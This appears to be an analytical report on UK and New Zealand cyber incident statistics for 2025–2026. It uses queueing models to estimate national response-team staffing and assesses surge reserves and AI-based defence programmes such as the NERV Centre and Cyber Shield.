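Some of the alarm over the 2025 figures was based on errors. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, told businesses that over half of the incidents were nationally significant, although 204 out of 429 is slightly under half. CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week* used the wrong category in its title, since four a week is the rate of nationally significant incidents. The NCSC counted 18 highly significant incidents that year, or about one every three weeks. That was still up from 12 the year before, the third annual rise in a row.

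A year later, the number of nationally significant incidents had fallen by 61%, to below its 2024 level. The total number of incidents fell by about a fifth, even though the NCSC received 6% more reports.

### Did the team reach a ceiling in 2025?

Before the 2026 figures came out, the near-identical totals of 430 and 429 had two possible explanations. The team might have been taking on as many cases as its staff could handle, which would keep the total flat however many victims asked for help. Or demand for help might have been steady, with more serious attacks making up a larger share of it.

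A rough calculation suggests that the team had not reached its limit in 2024. If a nationally significant incident takes five times as much work as any other the team supports, the load was equivalent to 786 ordinary incidents in 2024 and 1,245 in 2025. A team with no spare time in 2024 could not have done 58% more work the next year without more staff or shorter investigations. The loads would be equal only if a nationally significant incident took no more work than an ordinary one, which is hard to believe.

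The 2026 load on the same scale is 657, about half the 2025 load. If staffing stayed level, the team had spare capacity by then. The steady-demand explanation is no stronger, since demand for the team's help evidently varies a lot from year to year.

The simplest explanation for the fall is that there were fewer grave attacks, but the NCSC may also have applied its categories more strictly. A single flaw can produce a cluster of incidents. The SharePoint attacks of July 2025 fell within the 2025 reporting year. React2Shell fell within the 2026 reporting year without a visible rise in the total, so mass exploitation does not reliably show up in a national team's count.

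The category also doesn't show how much work a case needed. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the centre managed over 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the 12 months to May 2026, and linked about three-quarters of them to hostile states. That period overlaps the 2026 year by nine months, so many of those incidents must have fallen below the threshold for nationally significant incidents. Finding a foreign intruder who is lying low in a water company's network can take weeks, even if the intruder hasn't damaged anything yet.

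The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which became public at the start of September 2025, counts as one incident, even though the company reported about £196 million in direct costs. The NCSC said the attack also contributed to the economy's growth of only 0.1% that quarter.

Incident numbers rose elsewhere while the NCSC's fell. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, logged 1,371 cyber incidents from July to September 2026, its highest quarterly figure (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*). That is about three times as many as the NCSC receives in an average quarter. Reports from charities and voluntary groups nearly doubled in one quarter, from 79 to 145. Ransomware reports to the regulator have fallen every year since 2023, although criminals named about 50% more British victims on their own websites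 than in the previous year. Much of the growth therefore seems to be in smaller cases and data theft, which rarely reach the NCSC's incident team.

The team also decides which cases to take. If its queue gets too long, it can raise its threshold for accepting cases, and its totals can then look stable while more victims go without help. The NCSC could show whether this is happening by publishing the hours spent on each category of incident, the time from a report to the first call back, and the number of victims it referred elsewhere.

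### How a queue grows

Queueing theory explains why such a team can seem to be coping shortly before it falls behind. In the simplest model, one desk closes an average of μ cases a day, and new cases arrive at random at an average of λ a day. As long as λ is less than μ, a case takes an average of 1/(μ − λ) days from arrival to closure.

The formula follows from the average number of cases in hand and Little's law. Here ρ is λ/μ, the share of time the desk is busy. Over a long period, the number of cases in hand must go from three to four, for example, as often as it goes from four to three, so having four cases is ρ times as likely as having three. The same ratio holds between any other number of cases and the number below it, which makes the average number ρ/(1 − ρ). By Little's law, which holds for almost any queue, this average equals the arrival rate, λ, multiplied by the average time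 each case stays. Dividing it by λ therefore gives an average time of 1/(μ − λ).

For a desk that closes 20 cases a day:

| Arrivals a day | Share of time busy | Average cases in hand | Mean time to closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | 4 | a quarter of a day |
| 19 | 95% | 19 | one day |
| 24 | 100% | grows by 4 a day | keeps growing |

Increasing arrivals from 16 to 19, a rise of less than a fifth, quadruples the delay. At 24 arrivals the formula no longer applies because the backlog grows without limit. After 30 days the backlog reaches 120 cases, and a new report waits six days before anyone opens it.

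The backlog also outlasts the surge. If arrivals drop back to 16 a day, the desk can close four more incidents a day than it receives, and it needs another 30 days to catch up. If they drop only to 19, catching up takes 120 days. A manager who tracks only arrivals could think the crisis had ended months before the staff cleared the backlog.

The model assumes that arrivals are independent, that handling times follow a particular distribution (mostly short, with a few long), that the desk takes cases in order, and that everyone who joins the queue stays in it. None of these assumptions holds for real response teams. Many victims of the same flaw report at once, and a single investigation can take longer than a hundred others combined. Teams put hospitals ahead of hobby sites, and some victims give up waiting and hire a private firm.

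The first two differences make the delays worse. The mathematician John Kingman's 1961 approximation multiplies the simple model's waiting time by the average of two measures of variability, one for arrivals and one for handling times. Both measures equal 1 in the simple model. If the gaps between cases and the handling times each vary twice as much relative to their average, both measures rise to 4. The wait then grows from a fifth of a day to four-fifths at 16 arrivals a day, and from just under one day to nearly four at 19.

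Taking urgent cases first determines who waits, but it does not let a team handle more cases. A hospital gets an answer at once, while a small charity may wait weeks for one. This is the right choice for a national body, as long as someone checks the low-priority reports for any that an analyst misjudged.

### From reports to investigations

The desk in this example is busier than the NCSC's, which received about five reports a day in the 2026 year. At an hour each, reading them all would take one full-time person. The number may soon rise if Parliament passes the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, under which the NCSC would be notified of every serious incident at a regulated firm. Even if this added as many reports as the Information Commissioner's Office now receives, about 5,500 a year at the summer's rate, reading them would take three more people.

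Investigations are a different matter because they last so long. If each of the 337 incidents needed a lead from the incident team for 20 days, Little's law implies that about 18.5 would be open on an average day. A team with exactly that many leads would fall steadily behind. The standard formula for a queue with several servers, which the Danish engineer Agner Erlang worked out for telephone exchanges, gives the delay for larger teams, assuming that each lead handles one incident at a time:

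- 20 leads: a victim waits almost nine days on average.
- 22 leads: about two days.
- 24 leads: about 14 hours.

The last four leads in a team of 24 account for nearly all of the difference between a nine-day wait and a 14-hour wait. They look idle in a budget review because about a quarter of the team is free on an average day. No national team would let the victim of a serious incident wait nine days, so a team with only 20 leads would give each case less time, work weekends or take fewer cases.

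Keeping the average wait near 14 hours as the load grows would take these numbers:

| Incidents a year | Open on an average day | Leads needed on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 337 (as in 2026) | 18.5 | 24 |
| 438 (30% more, close to 2025) | 24 | 30 |
| 674 (double) | 37 | 44 |

Doubling the load takes 83% more leads, because a larger team can share its spare time more efficiently. Leave and training add about a sixth to the headcount. If each lead can run three incidents at once, all the numbers fall to a third, but each incident also needs technical investigators, who are not included in the table. The result depends heavily on the assumed average of 20 days per incident. If AI-run attacks affect more machines in each network and the average rises to 26 days, the team needs 30 leads even if the number of incidents stays the same.

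### What the staffing guides offer

Governments setting up a response team usually turn to one of a few guides, none of which contains a table like this. FIRST's services framework lists what a team might do for the organisations it serves. SIM3, a maturity model that many European teams use, scores how well a team has settled its organisation, people, tools and procedures. Both help a new team avoid gaps, but neither shows how many staff a given number of incidents requires. Carnegie Mellon's handbook for response teams describes the roles and skills a team needs, and treats team size as dependent on the team's services, its budget and the people it serves.

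A 2006 ENISA guide gives minimum staffing numbers: four full-time staff to issue advisories and handle incidents, six to eight for a full service during office hours, and about 12 for a 24-hour service. The guide bases these numbers on a team's services and opening hours and does not adjust them for the number of reports it receives.

The caution is reasonable. One incident may need an hour on the phone and another may need a dozen people for two months, so a fixed ratio of staff to incidents would mislead most teams. But a guide could still tell teams what to measure. With a year's records of how many incidents arrived, the hours per case in each category, and how many cases a lead can run at once, any team could calculate its own version of the table.

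A maximum waiting time would give a concrete meaning to the "adequate staffing levels" that the NIS2 directive requires. For instance, a government could promise that a victim of a nationally significant attack will speak to a lead within four hours, and an auditor could then check whether the team has enough people to keep that promise.

### A smaller country

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre publishes its figures every quarter. It responded to 1,164 reports from January to March 2026, up from 1,131 the quarter before (New Zealand's NCSC, 2026). It sent 77 of them for specialist technical support because of their potential national significance and handled the rest without it.

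At that rate New Zealand would have about 4,700 reports and 310 specialist cases in a year, compared with Britain's 1,831 and 337. Britain has roughly 13 times as many people, but New Zealand's centre also takes reports from individuals and small businesses, who in Britain would mostly go to the police. It probably also sets a lower bar for specialist help. Incident totals are therefore a poor basis for comparing the threat countries face or the staff they need.

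The most serious incidents show a small country's difficulty more clearly. New Zealand's NCSC's *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026) records three highly significant incidents in those three months, the first after at least 14 quarters without any since the 2021/22 financial year. If each had occupied five specialists for two months, the three together would have needed ten people for the whole quarter. A finance ministry would be unlikely to fund those ten people through three and a half years without such an incident.

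Small teams also have longer waits than large ones with the same proportion of spare staff. If the British example were split into two separate teams, each with half of the incidents and 12 of the 24 leads, the average wait would rise from 14 hours to more than two days, because one team can be overloaded while the other has people free. Two neighbouring countries could avoid most of the extra wait by agreeing to lend each other investigators. They would need to settle security clearances and the handling of evidence before the first request for help, since both take longer than a victim can wait.

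### Borrowing people in a surge

Every team's first reserve is overtime, which is easy to arrange. During the response to Log4Shell, security staff gave up holidays and weekends. This works for a few weeks, but tired analysts close fewer cases and miss more, so the handling rate falls just when the queue is longest. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) described front-line staff at the end of October as overwhelmed by attacks, vulnerabilities and false alarms. At the Japanese telecoms company NTT, colleagues of the chief cybersecurity strategist had complained of exhaustion.

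The second reserve is private incident-response firms. Most plans for a national emergency, including those suggested for CISA's forensic checks, rely partly on them. According to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), Reuters asked 16 cyber, technology and insurance companies how October had gone, and most reported large increases in breaches, many of 30% to 100%. Sygnia, an Israeli firm, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had in the first half of the year.

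The survey does not show that every firm was at capacity. Sophos and Huntress had about as many incidents as in October 2025. Rapid7's count rose 41%, but its number of severe incidents stayed level, and one of its vice presidents was wary of the claim that AI was overwhelming defenders. In Britain, staff at several response firms told Martin in November that they were turning clients away, while others called the work heavy but manageable. Some of the companies also sell protection against these attacks, so they may benefit from alarm about what happened in October.

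Even the moderate figures are enough to cause long delays. Firms have to balance keeping their specialists busy against leaving room for sudden demand, and a firm that charges by the hour will tend to keep them busy. If a firm normally uses 80% of its capacity, a 30% rise in cases takes it to 104%, and its backlog starts to grow. A firm that normally uses 75% would stay just below its limit, but its delays would be ten times as long.

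Longer cases have the same effect as more cases. Sophos had no more incidents than a year earlier, but its billable hours rose by 23%. If cases took 23% longer at a desk that receives 16 a day and can close 20, it could close only about 16.3 a day. Its average delay would rise from a quarter of a day to nearly four days, even with the same number of victims. The extra hours at Sophos may partly reflect customers buying more services, but a national team that tracks only its incident count would miss a change like this.

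A contract that gives a government the right to call a private firm is therefore worth much less than one that reserves named people or a fixed number of hours. Reserved hours cost money even in quiet months, when they may go unused. The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since 2025, addresses this by creating a reserve of private responders whose unused time can go to preparation, such as testing hospitals' networks. National teams could include the same clause in their own contracts.

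Secondments and volunteer reserves supply people who already know the national team's procedures. The NCSC has long brought in part-time staff from companies through its Industry 100 scheme, and Estonia has a volunteer cyber unit in its national defence league. Both cost little and tend to attract skilled people. But a reservist's employer will want them back during the kind of attack that leads the government to call them up. A government could reduce this conflict by recruiting reservists from universities, from retired responders and from sectors that attackers are hitting less.

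The timing of extra staff matters as much as their number. In the earlier example, 24 cases a day arrive at a desk that can close 20. If borrowed staff raise the rate to 26 after ten days, the backlog is 40 cases and takes 20 days to clear. If the same people start after 30 days, the backlog is 120 cases and takes 60 days to clear. The NVD's new analysts needed about six months of training, so surge staff who have never worked with the team will start adding capacity late even if they sign their contracts on time.

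The response body can probably add capacity fastest by drawing on its own staff in other jobs, such as people who test networks or write guidance. It would have to train them once a year and decide in advance which of their tasks can stop.

### AI as extra capacity

Britain is putting far more money into automation than into any of the reserves it has announced. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, describes three programmes. In Project DROMOS, the government tested advanced AI systems on its own networks, first in a four-week pilot and then on live systems. The project found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities". The NERV Centre has £70 million to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Cyber Shield has £60 million for its first phase, a network of AI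 agents that would detect and block attacks inside organisations. The NCSC would supply the platform and intelligence about attackers, and security companies and open-source developers would build the agents.

These programmes act on different parts of the queue. A tool that helps responders finish sooner raises μ, and near the limit even a small gain is valuable. At 19 cases a day, raising the handling rate from 20 to 22 cuts the average delay from a day to a third of a day. But scanners tend to find more cases that need a person, and if the same programme adds two of these a day, the average delay returns to one day.

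The NCSC already has one service that works this way on a large scale. Early Warning tells organisations about signs of a possible break-in that the centre has detected, and in the 2026 year it alerted 8,500 of them, about 25 for every incident the team supported. The alerts take little labour because software can send them. If one in 20 recipients had then needed a lead from the incident team, that would have been 425 cases, more than the team handled all year.

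The NERV Centre could produce far more findings. If it scanned 10,000 organisations and found 20 possible weaknesses in each, it would have 200,000 findings. Spending half an hour confirming each one and explaining it to the owner would take 100,000 hours, or a year's work for 56 people. £70 million would cover this work, since it would pay 70 specialists for ten years at £100,000 a year each, including overheads. The split between staff and computing therefore matters, but officials have not yet published it.

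Suppose following up a scan finding takes the national team two hours and handling an incident takes 160. Scanning then saves the team time only if more than one finding in 80 (1.25%) would otherwise have led to a break-in that the team had to handle. Attackers use about 1.4% of published flaws, and the chance that any one organisation is hit through a particular flaw is much smaller, so indiscriminate scanning would take more time than it saved. About 4% of the SharePoint servers exposed in July 2025 are known to have been broken into, so chasing their owners would have avoided about three times as many hours of incident work as it took.

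The calculation counts only the team's own hours, but an attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover costs the country so much that preventing one would justify a great deal of wasted scanning. The NERV Centre will still do the most good if it starts with weaknesses that attackers are already using on internet-facing systems. In the NCSC's figures, 88% of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote services. A scanner can directly find weaknesses in public-facing applications and remote services. It can help with misuse of valid accounts if it also checks for leaked passwords, but it does little about phishing.

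Cyber Shield comes closer to reducing the number of incidents, since an attack that software blocks needs no investigator. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes the aim more broadly, as "agentic detection, analysis and response". The agents will sometimes be wrong. If 1,000 organisations each get one alert a day that a person needs ten minutes to dismiss, that takes about 61,000 hours a year, the work of 34 full-time staff spread across those organisations. An agent with permission to disconnect machines can also interrupt a business by itself, and Cloudflare's outage during the React2Shell response shows how a hurried defensive change can take down sites that no attacker has touched.

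A fair trial would record the attacks blocked, the false alarms, and the hours staff spent on both at each organisation, and compare these figures with those from similar organisations that had not yet joined. This comparison is possible only in the first phase, because once the network is national, no organisations will be left outside it.

### Who gains first

The NCSC expects that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" as AI spreads. It argues that defenders own or run the systems under attack, so they can install monitoring, change the set-up and decide what counts as normal behaviour, while an intruder has to work in an environment someone else controls. The centre adds that the advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment and clear direction.

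On the same day in November, Horne warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Both statements can be true only if attackers gain first and defenders later. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) gives part of the reason, which is that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing what they want. A criminal can also start using a new tool the day it appears, while a hospital has to buy it, test it, connect it to old equipment and find someone to read the results.

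The benefit of patches is delayed in the same way. Horne said that big suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in one update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the month before. Each fix eventually helps defenders, but until they install it, attackers can use it to find the flaw. The NCSC says that even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws for which a patch already existed. So a wave of patches widens the gap between organisations that install them quickly and those that don't before it makes everyone safer.

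When Horne spoke, officials could still say that experts had not seen exploitation rise in step with discoveries. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws had by then more than doubled since the first half of the year, so the officials' reassurance was already doubtful when they gave it.

How long attackers keep their lead depends mostly on how many owners use the control they have over their systems. Large companies with their own security staff can use it, but a charity that has just reported its first breach usually cannot. Neither can a firm whose firewall only the maker can update, like those that attackers entered in October through PHP. Horne blamed decades of doing "tech on the cheap", including running old systems after support for them has ended. The government plans to consult on making technology companies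 liable for breaches that insecure products cause, which would shift some of the cost to the companies best able to prevent them. Such a law would take years to change the products in use.

Defenders' structural advantage helps little if nobody uses it, as the AI Security Institute's December test showed on an undefended network. The NCSC's argument holds only if someone, or some reliable software, is monitoring the network.

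Attackers have staffing limits too. Sygnia's chief executive told Reuters about an American firm that tried to pay a ransomware gang, which replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity. Breaking in now takes little effort, but negotiating with victims still takes the criminals' time, which may hold down the number of extortion cases for a while. A response body should not rely on this, because software can write to victims as easily as it can scan them, and a gang that automates its negotiations would remove one of the few bottlenecks on the attackers' side.
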